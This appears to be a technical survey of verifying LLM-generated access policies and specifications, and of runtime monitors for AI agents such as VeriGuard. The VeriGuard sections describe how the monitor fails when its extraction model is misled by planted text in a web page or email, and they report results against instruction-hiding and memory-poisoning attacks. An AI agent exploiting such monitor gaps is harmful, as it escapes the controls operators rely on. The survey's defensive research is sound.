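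The generated tests provide less independent evidence than they appear to. A rule may refuse the request it should allow because the request lacks a field the rule checks, so the system reads the conditions in the generated code and adds any missing fields to the test. This repairs badly written tests but also hides some faults in the rule. If the model invents a requirement that the patient be on a certain ward, the system can add that ward to the test, and the rule passes. The system repairs the request that the rule should refuse by breaking one of the conditions in the code, so this test can't reveal a condition that the code lacks.

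An earlier version of the system, which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, passed 82% of the tests for requests that should be allowed, counting only policies that compiled. The newer version passes about 95%. It accepts fewer policies and differs in several other ways, but some of the increase probably comes from fitting the tests to the code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that passing all the checks doesn't prove that a rule has the same meaning as the original policy, and they plan to generate the tests independently.

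### A condition can be present and wrong

Astrogator compares what a script does with a statement that the user has confirmed. The Rego guardrails establish only that a condition of the right kind appears somewhere in the code. A rule can contain every condition in the policy and still combine them wrongly. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company whose finance managers can't issue payments outside business hours. The invoice must also be approved, except when the manager is using the company's network. In Cedar, an access-rule language from Amazon, a model might write roughly this:

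```cedar
permit(principal, action == Action::"IssuePayment", resource)
when { principal.isFinanceManager &&
       context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit(principal, action == Action::"IssuePayment", resource)
when { principal.isFinanceManager && context.companyNetwork };
```

All the conditions are there, but a manager in the office can issue a payment at three in the morning, because Cedar allows a request if either rule permits it and no other rule forbids it. The exception for the company's network should lift only the need for approval:

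```cedar
context.businessHours && (resource.approved || context.companyNetwork)
```

A comparison of behaviour would reveal the difference between the two versions. A search for missing conditions would not.

Ownership can also mean something other than an "owner" field. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a bookshop application whose documentation lets publishers view their own books but doesn't define "own". In the program's code, a book's owner is its publisher, but according to a comment elsewhere, a publisher named Dante may also view one of William's books. A rule that only compares owners would satisfy the ownership guardrail but prevent Dante from viewing that book.

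Sharing causes the same problem more generally. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a system that enforces access rules while an application runs, reports that owner-only rules blocked three of five legitimate requests in artificial cases with complicated sharing. In Kanboard, a real project-management program, such a rule blocked a project member from a task that an administrator had shared. "Their own" means the owner in many policies, but the phrase alone doesn't show which relationships an application counts.

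### How much the narrow languages help

Astrogator depends heavily on how narrow Ansible is. The reference solutions in its benchmark have 1.67 steps on average and never more than four. Loops are simple, most steps call a module with a limited job, and queries and scripts share a vocabulary of files, users and packages. Councilman and colleagues doubt that the approach would work for Python or C, because a query language for these would either exclude much of what programs do or need the low-level details it was supposed to hide. Even within Ansible, the method doesn't handle shell commands. The prompt told the models not to use them, but 130 scripts did, and Astrogator rejected all of those scripts.

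*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an access-rule language that leaves out general loops and limits other features so that a compiler can translate its rules exactly into formulas that a solver can always decide. The solver can then check whether two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests and, if they don't, produce a request on which they differ. In the paper's examples, translating and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average. Cutler and colleagues know of no earlier access-rule language that allows such an exact translation, and their comparisons include Rego. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system lacks one, so it has to rely on a few tests and a search for expected conditions.

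A narrow language doesn't ensure that a model gets the meaning right. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to translate 375 sets of requirements into Cedar. GPT-6 Astra's results were valid 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5's 100%, but only 34% and 31%, respectively, passed every check on which requests they allowed. The language's restrictions make such errors detectable, provided somebody has stated exactly which requests the rules should allow.

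Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, construct that statement in small pieces. A language model proposes a condition for each sentence of the requirements, and a reviewer approves or rejects it after seeing a plain-English version beside the original sentence. The reviewer can be a person or another language model. From the approved conditions, the system calculates a "floor", the requests that the rules must allow, and a "ceiling", the most that they may allow. A solver then checks that

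```
floor  ⊆  requests the rules allow  ⊆  ceiling
```

and returns a counterexample if either part fails, which the model uses to repair the rules. The results matched independently prepared reference rules in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly.

This is closer to Astrogator than to the Rego guardrails, because it compares the whole program's behaviour with an approved statement. Like Astrogator, it depends on the reviewer. In one example, members of a band may download tracks from its album. If the reviewer approves the condition that a user's role is "band member", members of every other band can download them too. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can catch this mistake, because the solver compares the rules with the approved conditions.

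### When a fact or a phrase is missing

A gap in Astrogator's knowledge base usually causes a false alarm. If the knowledge base lacks a second valid path to zsh, Astrogator rejects a working script that uses it, and the user loses time but nothing harmful runs. The Rego guardrails raise no alarm when a phrase is missing from their list. They don't cover "during business hours" or limits on why someone may use the data. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe models that turn "the assigned nurse" into a rule for all nurses, or drop "for their team". Neither guardrail checks for these errors, so a rule that is too generous can pass every check.

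The schema can also be incomplete. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system tells the model to use only the fields in the schema, which stops the model from inventing a field such as `input.user.department`. But if the policy depends on the user's department and the schema has no field for it, the model can't express that part of the policy correctly.

Vatsa and colleagues' system refers this case to a reviewer. When a condition needs a field that the schema lacks, the model proposes an addition, which the reviewer must approve before the work continues. The system also asks the reviewer whether a list of permitted cases is complete if the requirements don't specify this. *BACGUARD* takes a similar approach to ownership while the application is running. It allows clearly legitimate requests, blocks clearly illegitimate ones, and refers a request to the application or to further review if the application's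 data leave the answer unclear.

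## VeriGuard: a proved policy that reads its inputs through a language model

Astrogator and AutoCedar check a script or a set of access rules before anyone uses it. An AI agent chooses its actions as it works, so its operator also needs to check each action at run time. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that works at both stages. Before the agent starts, a language model turns a safety rule into a short Python function, the policy, and a verifier tries to prove that the policy meets a specification. While the agent works, the policy serves as a runtime monitor and allows or refuses each action. But another language model has to read the agent's text and fill in the policy's inputs, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

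Runtime monitoring is the most mature way to apply formal methods to agents, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies. It is also the only one the survey found in production use, although its guarantees cover only a single action or a short sequence of actions.

### From a safety request to a proved policy

VeriGuard starts with a request in plain language and a description of the agent's task, data and inputs and outputs. It then takes five steps:

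1. A language model writes the policy and lists the arguments it needs, with their types. The policy returns True or False and a reason.
2. The model writes constraints, which are if–then statements about when the policy should allow or refuse an action.
3. The model looks for ambiguities, hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and the user answers the questions this raises. If no user is available, the model picks the most plausible reading and records it as a default assumption.
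4. The model writes tests and repairs the policy until it passes them all or reaches a limit on attempts.
5. The model rewrites the constraints as preconditions and postconditions for Nagini, a program verifier for Python. Nagini tries to prove the Hoare triple {C_pre} p {C_post}, where p is the policy. If it fails, the model uses the error message to revise the policy or the constraints and tries again, up to a limit.

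The constraints are weak evidence of what the user wanted, because a model writes them from the same request as the policy and also sees the policy's code when it revises them. Maji's experiment with clinical trials showed how much a shared input can inflate agreement between a program and its specification. The last step can also succeed because the model relaxed a correct constraint instead of repairing the policy. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on the user checking the constraints by hand, but nobody does this when VeriGuard runs on default assumptions.

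### A rule about company email

One sample request in the paper is "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". If all the company's addresses end in `@example.com`, a simple policy would be:

```python
def policy(arguments):
    for address in arguments["recipients"]:
        if not address.endswith("@example.com"):
            return False, "Outside address: " + address
    return True, "All recipients are in the company"
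```

The triple to prove is:

```
{ recipients is a list of strings }
  allowed, reason = policy(arguments)
{ allowed is True if and only if every address in recipients
  ends with "@example.com" }
```

The loop invariant is that every address visited so far ends with `@example.com`. This is true at the start because the loop has visited no addresses. If the next address has a different ending, the function returns False, which is correct because the list contains an outside address. If the loop reaches the end of the list, every address has the required ending, so the function correctly returns True. The proof covers lists of any length.

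### The step that the proof doesn't cover

When the agent is about to send a message, VeriGuard gives a language model the agent's instructions, its output and any other context. The model returns the policy's arguments, in this case the list of recipients. Miculicich and colleagues use a model because an agent's data may be unstructured, and fixed code for reading it would be less flexible.

VeriGuard's prompt for writing policies includes an example of this extraction. The input text is a request to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", and the extracted list contains alex@example.com and dona@example.com. The second address appears nowhere in the text, so the model would have to guess it from the name and the other address. The prompt used at run time has a better example, where the agent has looked up Dona's address and the text includes the result. The address is still wrong in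 the sample reasoning ("dng@example.com"), but it is correct in the final list. These are teaching examples, not failures observed in use, but a model that follows the first one will fill in addresses it hasn't seen.

Suppose Dona works for a supplier and her real address is dona@supplier.com. The agent's mail tool has this address, but the extraction model gives the policy dona@example.com. The policy receives two company addresses and returns True, and the message leaves the company. Nagini's proof remains valid because it applies to the list the policy received.

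If s is the agent's action and f(s) is the list that the model extracts from it, the difference is:

```
proved:  policy allows the list L  ⇔  every address in L is a company address
wanted:  policy allows f(s)        ⇒  every address that s sends to
                                      is a company address
```

The second statement follows from the first only if f(s) contains every address the message will go to. If the model invents an outside address, VeriGuard blocks a harmless message. If the model omits or replaces a real outside address, a forbidden message can go out. An empty list also passes, because it contains no outside address. A stricter policy could refuse empty lists, but it couldn't check the list against the message, because it never receives the message.

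Attackers may be able to cause such errors. The extraction model reads the agent's whole context, which can include a web page or an email that an attacker wrote. Moon and colleagues found that false comments misled LLM judges, and a planted sentence could mislead this model in the same way.

### Getting the facts without a language model

The email rule often has a simpler solution. If the mail tool takes its recipients as a list, a few lines of ordinary code can pass that same list to the policy, and f(s) is then exact. This is harder when the relevant facts are scattered through a conversation or the agent writes its own commands.

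In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a monitor that accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. If the agent claims that the user has approved a transfer, the monitor ignores the claim. It needs no language model at run time and decides within microseconds. In simulated airline customer service, the share of data-changing calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a simulated shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. In a banking test, however, the restriction on facts blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in a bill that the agent had read.

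*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in an isolated copy of the system, infers its effects from its system calls, and keeps the effects only if a policy allows them. Properties of the policy can be proved in Lean, but the guarantee holds only if the inferred effects are correct. The inference is therefore part of the trusted base, like VeriGuard's extraction model, but it relies on what the command did rather than on text about it.

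*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal monitors on recorded agent runs and found that the monitors' usefulness depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the specification language could express.

### Actions whose purpose matters

Whether to allow an action sometimes depends on its purpose, which may not be recorded anywhere. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) separates dangers that a fixed rule can detect from dangers that depend on intent. A rule can block a command to delete an entire file system because the command contains a recognisable pattern. But a command to display a stored password can be identical whether the agent is debugging a program or stealing passwords, so a rule that checks only the command has to treat both cases alike.

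A rule with more information can separate some of these cases. Tether can allow an upload and later refuse the identical command, because in the meantime the agent has copied a confidential file into the report it is uploading. But if the verdict really depends on why the agent wants a password, somebody has to judge the reason. VeriGuard could include an argument such as `is_debugging` in its policy:

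```python
def policy(arguments):
    return arguments["is_debugging"], "Only debugging may read passwords"
```

It would be easy to prove that this function allows access exactly when the argument is true. But the decision would depend entirely on the extraction model, so the proof would add nothing to a plain LLM judge.

Organisations can sometimes avoid the problem by rewriting a rule. Hong and colleagues found no fixed check for an airline's rule that the agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The rule leaves open what counts as asking. They suggest a substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this reliably, but it is too strict, because it also blocks the tools for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

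### Results under attack

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in ten settings, such as finance and online shopping. Some attacks hide instructions in data that the agent reads, and others plant false entries in its memory. For comparison, they built a guardrail that receives the same information as VeriGuard but only asks a language model whether the action complies with the rules.

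With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of the attacks succeeded. VeriGuard and the plain guardrail both cut this to 0%, and both also stopped every attack with the other three models. They differed in how many of the user's original tasks the agent still completed. The paper gives averages of 63.3% for VeriGuard and 40.2% for the guardrail with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the guardrail's results for the four kinds of attack average 46.2%, so the printed figure exaggerates the gap. The table below gives task success averaged from the separate results:

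| Model | No attack | Attack, plain guardrail | Attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage is consistent, but it may have little to do with the proved policy. Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding when the policy refuses an action, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

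| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the agent's action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

One action can involve several tool calls, some of them harmless, so stopping a single call preserves more of the agent's work than blocking the whole action. Asking the agent for a new plan preserves much more, but is unsafe on its own because the agent can go ahead anyway. When this was the only response used, a third of the attacks that hid instructions in the agent's data succeeded. VeriGuard's main results come from the combination in the last row.

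Without the request for a new plan, VeriGuard completed 44.6% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the plain guardrail. Miculicich and colleagues don't report results for the guardrail with such a request. The request may therefore account for the whole difference in task success, and an unproved check could make it too. It may also explain why agents under attack did slightly better with VeriGuard than agents that weren't attacked.

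### Results on access rules

Two other benchmarks test only whether the system allows and refuses the right actions. In EICU-AC, an agent answers questions from intensive-care databases, and each role, such as doctor or administrator, may see only certain data. VeriGuard decided every case correctly with each of three models. This score covers the whole system, including the extraction step, so a language model can extract a policy's arguments reliably when the situation is simple enough.

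Mind2Web-SC has rules that bar certain users from certain activities on the web. Here AGrail, which keeps a changing collection of safety checks and uses a language model to apply them, was more accurate. Both systems used GPT-4o:

| | Accuracy | Violations caught | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | 95.1% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| AGrail | 98.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

VeriGuard caught one percentage point more violations than AGrail, but about one in eleven of its refusals was a mistake, compared with one in a hundred for AGrail. Miculicich and colleagues argue that catching violations matters more for security. That is reasonable when a single violation could do serious harm, but the gain is small beside the extra false alarms. AGrail's figures come from its own paper, so small differences in set-up could also affect the comparison.

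### What the proof added

Miculicich and colleagues measured each step's contribution by adding the steps one at a time and rerunning the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first version of the policy cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. Resolving ambiguities and testing the code brought it to 0%, before the proof step with Nagini. The benchmark couldn't show any added protection from the proof because no successful attacks remained.

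This experiment is also hard to reconcile with the main results. With the first policy in place, 31.75% of the attacks on the agent's memory reportedly succeeded, but in the main results only 15% of the same kind of attack succeeded against an agent with no defence.

The proof could still protect against mistakes that neither the tests nor the attacks happened to expose. Suppose the model had written this condition for the email rule:

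```python
arguments["recipients"][0].endswith("@example.com")
```

It checks only the first recipient, so it passes every test with a single recipient. Nagini would fail to prove the postcondition, because a list with a company address first and an outside address second violates it. An attacker who knows the policy can look for such a case, whereas a fixed benchmark contains only the attacks its designers thought of. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, if 400 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

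A better experiment would plant subtle faults in policies and count how many reach the agent with and without the verifier. It would also help to know how often Nagini completes its proof, which Miculicich and colleagues don't report. They say that Nagini may be unable to express some complex properties.

### How long a generate-and-verify loop takes

VeriGuard stops after a fixed number of failed attempts, and someone has to choose that number. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, propose a formula for the expected length of loops in which a language model writes something and a verifier checks it. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and confirming the proof with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability, δ, and after a failure the loop repeats that stage.

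Let E be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The loop always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started:

```
E = 1 + (1 − δ)E,   so   E = 1/δ
four stages:   1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ
```

If half of all attempts succeed, the loop takes eight attempts on average. If 30% succeed, it takes about 13.

A time limit has to allow for unusually long runs as well as average ones. The loop needs more than k attempts exactly when the first k contain at most three successes. With δ = 0.5 and k = 16, this happens in about 1.1% of runs. The paper's formula for long runs gives at most 0.012% because it leaves out a factor that grows with k, so a time limit based on it would be too low.

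Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials whose averages closely match 4/δ. A program drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without running a language model or verifier, and the experiment took a tenth of a second. The trials confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real loops. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

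The assumption of a fixed δ is doubtful, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose δ is 0.9 for half of the problems and 0.1 for the rest. The average δ of 0.5 gives an estimate of eight attempts, but the true average is (4/0.9 + 4/0.1)/2, or about 22. Dantas and colleagues take δ values of 0.36 to 0.88 from earlier studies. These values are averages over many problems, so applying the formula to them can greatly underestimate the number of attempts.

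Some problems may have no chance of being solved. For some MBPP problems, GPT-4 wrote a hundred wrong programs in a row, which would almost never happen if its chance of success on each attempt were fixed near its average. A loop also has no chance of success if Nagini can't express the property that a policy needs. Such a loop would run forever without a limit on attempts.

The chance can also change during a run, because a counterexample from the verifier may help the model and a long record of failed attempts may confuse it. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest monitoring the recent success rate and clearing the model's context if the rate falls below 0.3. Their formula can still give a rough budget if somebody has measured δ separately for each stage on similar problems.

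### Policies that are provable but wrong

A loop can also finish quickly because its specification is weak. The formula counts attempts until the verifier accepts, whatever the specification requires. For example, a policy with the postcondition `ensures true` will pass at once.

As with the Rego and Cedar rules, a model's translation of a written policy can be valid code with the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that this is common. A proof based on such a translation can give false assurance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may also add a rule that the text doesn't support.

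Yu and colleagues measured how often model-written rules are too badly formed to work. Of 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy, 29 had such a defect, as did 7 of 53 from a shop's policy. The shop's policy required the agent to verify the customer's identity at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the identity check was done, including the customer lookup tools that the check needed. No conversation could have got past the identity check, yet a verifier could prove that a program enforces the rule exactly. Yu and colleagues caught these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the inputs they accept, without using a prover. They needed the same checks for rules from a much larger model.

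Some well-formed rules are wrong. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues find such errors by testing the rules on recorded conversations in which an unmonitored agent completed its task. This error was easy to spot because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests.

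A replay of this kind is good at finding rules that are too strong, but a rule that is too weak looks normal because it refuses few legitimate calls. In a separate test with a travel agent, one precondition was weaker than the policy's wording, and an attack used the gap to add an entry to the user's calendar.

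## Verus-SpecGym: testing whether a specification matches the request

The reversed rule about overdue bills was valid code, and a verifier could have proved that a program enforced it. To measure how often models write specifications like this, researchers need requests whose right and wrong behaviour is already known, such as programming contest problems. In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a benchmark of 581 problems from the contest website Codeforces. An AI agent reads each problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, the program verifier for Rust, but doesn't write the program. The agent works in an environment called Verus-SpecGym, which then tests the specification on known right and wrong inputs and outputs.

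### A formal definition of faithfulness

A contest problem determines which inputs are valid and which outputs are right for each of them. All these input–output pairs together form a set, R_request. The agent's specification determines a set too, R_spec, made up of every pair whose input meets the precondition and whose output meets the postcondition. The specification is faithful if the two sets are equal:

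```
faithful:           R_spec = R_request
accepts too much:   R_spec has a pair that R_request lacks
rejects too much:   R_request has a pair that R_spec lacks
```

A postcondition that accepts too much is too weak, and one that rejects too much is too strong.

Preconditions have the opposite effect, because a program only has to work on the inputs that its precondition allows. A precondition that rejects valid inputs lets wrong programs pass, as happened when the precondition for `remove_duplicates` allowed only lists without repeats. If a precondition accepts invalid inputs, the program must handle cases that never occur, and a correct program may fail to verify.

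### Four faulty specifications for one search

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a simple search. The input is a sorted list `arr` of n numbers and a number k. The program must return the first position at which k occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if k isn't in the list. Leaving out the limits on size, a faithful specification looks roughly like this:

```rust
// precondition: the list has n elements and is sorted
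arr.len() == n &&
forall|i, j| 0 <= i <= j < n ==> arr[i] <= arr[j]

// postcondition: pos is the first position of k, or -1
if pos == -1 {
    forall|i| 0 <= i < n ==> arr[i] != k
} else {
    0 <= pos < n && arr[pos] == k &&
    forall|i| 0 <= i < pos ==> arr[i] != k
}
```

Each of the following mistakes makes it unfaithful in a different way. Except in the second row, the list is [10,20,20,20,30].

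| Mistake | Test that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | Rejects this list, which is valid | A program that finds the wrong copy of k can pass |
| The precondition checks only the length | Accepts [3,2,3], which isn't sorted | A correct binary search fails |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | Rejects −1 for k = 24, the right answer | Every program fails |
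| The postcondition requires only that `arr[pos]` equals k | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the first is 1 | A program that finds the wrong copy of k can pass |

The mistake in the first row is easy to overlook. An ordinary binary search looks at the middle of the list and stops as soon as it finds k. If no number occurs twice, it always finds the first occurrence of k, so Verus could prove this program correct. Given the list above and k = 20, it would return 2 instead of 1.

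### Running specifications on contestants' attacks

A Verus specification is a logical statement that a computer can't normally run. Agarwal and colleagues therefore test it in up to three steps:

1. Verus tries to prove that the specification accepts the test case.
2. Verus tries to prove that the specification rejects it.
3. If neither proof succeeds, a tool translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the test case.

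The translation turns a statement about all i below n into a loop over those values, so the method works only for statements about limited ranges. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature to cover sets, maps and statements about several variables at once. They left out the proof that the Rust code means the same as the specification, because this proof can fail for technical reasons. Readers of the scores therefore also have to trust the translator.

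Codeforces' official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so they can't expose a specification that accepts too much. The site's "hacks" provide the missing invalid inputs and wrong outputs. A hack is an input that one contestant designs to break another's solution after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, a faithful precondition must reject it. If the input is valid and the solution gives a wrong answer, a faithful postcondition must reject that answer. If the solution gives a correct answer, the specification must accept it.

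On average, each problem has about 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs, and about 78 right and 55 wrong outputs. The wrong outputs come from programs that people believed were correct, so they are probably harder to reject than the outputs that Lahiri altered mechanically to score Dafny specifications. But a specification that passes every test may still be unfaithful on inputs that no contestant thought of.

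### Results for models from early 2026

Each agent could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on a problem. It could run Verus, read the documentation and check its draft against three sample tests, none of which contained an invalid input or a wrong output. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test, including the hidden ones.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests it had to accept |
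|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The last column excludes tests with invalid inputs or wrong outputs. There, Codex is only six points behind Gemini. The gap grows to 20 points on the full tests because many of Codex's specifications accept inputs or outputs they should reject.

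In one problem, the program has to split the whole numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. Codex's postcondition only excluded pairs in which both numbers are even. For the range from 3 to 6, it accepted the pair (3,6), although 3 divides both. A correct program would satisfy this postcondition, so verifying such a program wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

Other specifications were impossible to satisfy. In one problem, the program must find a point that lies in all but at most one of the given rectangles, and the input is guaranteed to have such a point. Codex and Gemini left this guarantee out of the precondition, so their specifications allowed inputs such as three rectangles that don't touch each other. No right answer exists for that input, so no program could have passed verification.

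Gemini also failed a problem about counting the points with whole-number coordinates inside a group of circles. Its postcondition recalculated the answer by sorting and merging intervals, and rejected the correct answer, 13, for two overlapping circles. Opus 4.6 passed with a simpler specification that counted the points column by column. A specification that recalculates the answer is itself a program and can have bugs.

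Models often solved a problem correctly but wrote a wrong specification for it. Codex's specification failed for 245 problems. Agarwal and colleagues could check its Python solutions to 187 of these, and 153 (82%) were correct. Codex's results also varied a lot between runs. In three separate runs, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 76% of the problems but all three times for only 35%.

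The open models scored low partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. This shows that they struggled with Verus, but not that they misunderstood the request. The models in the table date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

Newer models still make many mistakes on a related task. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) has agents write checks for 291 requirements stated in ordinary language. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks had a detection rate of 81.8% and a false-alarm rate of 23.0%, compared with 65.3% and 20.6% for Claude Opus 5's. GLM-5.3, an open model, had the best balance, at 74.2% and 15.1%.

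### Using a language model as a filter

An LLM judge is a cheaper way to assess a specification, since it needs no collection of known wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues had Codex judge the 527 specifications it had written that compiled. It saw the problem, a few of the original tests and the specification. The tests classified 336 of these specifications as right and 191 as wrong:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
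|---|---|---|
| 336 right specifications | 310 | 26 |
| 191 wrong specifications | 49 | 142 |

Suppose a developer used only the specifications that the judge accepted. The share of wrong ones would fall from 36.2% to 13.6%:

```
w = share of specifications that are wrong    = 191/527 = 36.2%
a = share of wrong ones that the judge accepts =  49/191 = 25.7%
c = share of right ones that the judge accepts = 310/336 = 92.3%

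wrong share after filtering = wa / (wa + (1 − w)c) = 49/359 = 13.6%
```

If the judge had accepted all 336 correct specifications, the result would have been 12.7%, so its false rejections hardly affect the quality of the specifications it accepts. But the developer loses 26 usable specifications, or one in 13, though some of these may have real faults that the tests missed.

The filter is useful, but about one in seven accepted specifications is still wrong, and a verifier would prove programs correct against it. That share also depends on how many specifications were wrong before filtering. At Gemini's error rate of 22.2%, 7.4% of the accepted specifications would be wrong, assuming the same judge was equally accurate on Gemini's work. Running the judge again would probably help less than the first time, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

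### Translating a specification back into English

A judge model that has read a request to sort a list is biased toward reading the specification as a description of sorting, and it may overlook what is missing. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by splitting the job between two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and the other compares this translation with the request without seeing the specification.

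One of their examples is a request to remove the front element of an array. The Dafny specification contains this postcondition:

```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, a range excludes its end, so the result c keeps everything except the last element. The first model wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one", and the second detected that this contradicts the request.

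Amster and colleagues tested the method on 62 short textbook programs in Dafny and on variants of them. For the faulty variants, they used versions in which somebody had altered the request or the specification, and all of these still passed the Dafny verifier. They also rewrote specifications without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well simply by noticing edits. The translations came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

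| Method | Faithful specifications rejected | Faulty ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 20% | about 12% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 14% | 8% |
| Two models, with the list | 8% | 6% |

About half of the improvement comes from the list, which is much simpler to add than a second model. Results on mathematical theorems in three proof assistants were similar overall. The advantage of a separate translation shrank with better judges, and it disappeared for the strongest judge tested when that judge saw both the specification and the translation.

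All three methods accepted a smaller share of faulty specifications than Codex did as a judge, but their tasks were easier. The programs were short, and most of the faults were deliberate. Codex had to find mistakes it had made while trying to write a correct specification, and it may have misread the problem the same way when writing and when judging.

### Comparing specifications by proof

Tests cover only some inputs. If a trusted specification exists, a verifier can compare a new one with it on all inputs. *VerusEval* (October 2026) does this for Verus. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition that a model wrote, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. Verus tries to prove four statements:

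```
P₀ ⇒ P    the new precondition allows every input the reference allows
Q  ⇒ Q₀   the new postcondition excludes every output the reference excludes
P  ⇒ P₀   the reference allows every input the new precondition allows
Q₀ ⇒ Q    the reference excludes every output the new postcondition excludes
```

If the first two hold, any program that meets the new specification also meets the reference. If all four hold, the specifications are equivalent.

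The researchers had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 small tasks in various set-ups. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results they could assess. They then checked whether each specification was trivial, ran it on test cases and compared it with the reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

One accepted specification was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be in the collection. Given [1,2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

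Passing the tests was weak evidence that a specification matched the reference. Of the 4,749 specifications that passed every available test, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. To see which differences tests miss, the researchers also made 943 small changes to specifications already proved equivalent. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes. One missed change removed the condition that N must be greater than 0. Every invalid input in the tests broke the rule that the array must have N elements, so the weakened precondition still rejected all of them.

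Agarwal and colleagues had far more test cases per problem, and contestants had designed many of them to cause failures, so their tests probably miss less. But the same kind of gap could remain, so some specifications they counted as correct may be wrong.

The 63.2% figure also doesn't mean that the other 36.8% were wrong, because Verus may fail to prove a true statement and the reference may be at fault. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest element of an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for this task did, so the comparison had marked them as different. After the researchers added the requirement, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the reference.

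The models tested were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. But measuring success by verification alone is risky regardless of the models' age. With GPT-4o, 77.0% of results from the AutoVerus method passed the verifier, compared with 73.4% from a competing method, StarVerus. However, about one in eight of AutoVerus's postconditions excluded nothing, compared with one in 250 of StarVerus's.

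### How faulty code misleads the specification

Contest agents write a specification before any program exists, but developers more often want to check existing code. A model that writes the specification will usually see that code. If the code is wrong, the model may describe what the code does instead of what the user wanted.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs originally written by people for programming contests. They gave a model the contest problem and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had it write a specification for the verifier Frama-C. If the program is faulty, verification against a faithful specification should fail.

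For each model, only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a specification that the researchers classified as faithful. Most of the others didn't compile, were wrong in some other way or were too complicated to classify. In 185 cases, the faulty program passed verification:

| Model | Faithful specifications | Faulty program passed: specification followed the code | Faulty program passed: specification too weak |
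|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 24.6% | 48 | 35 |
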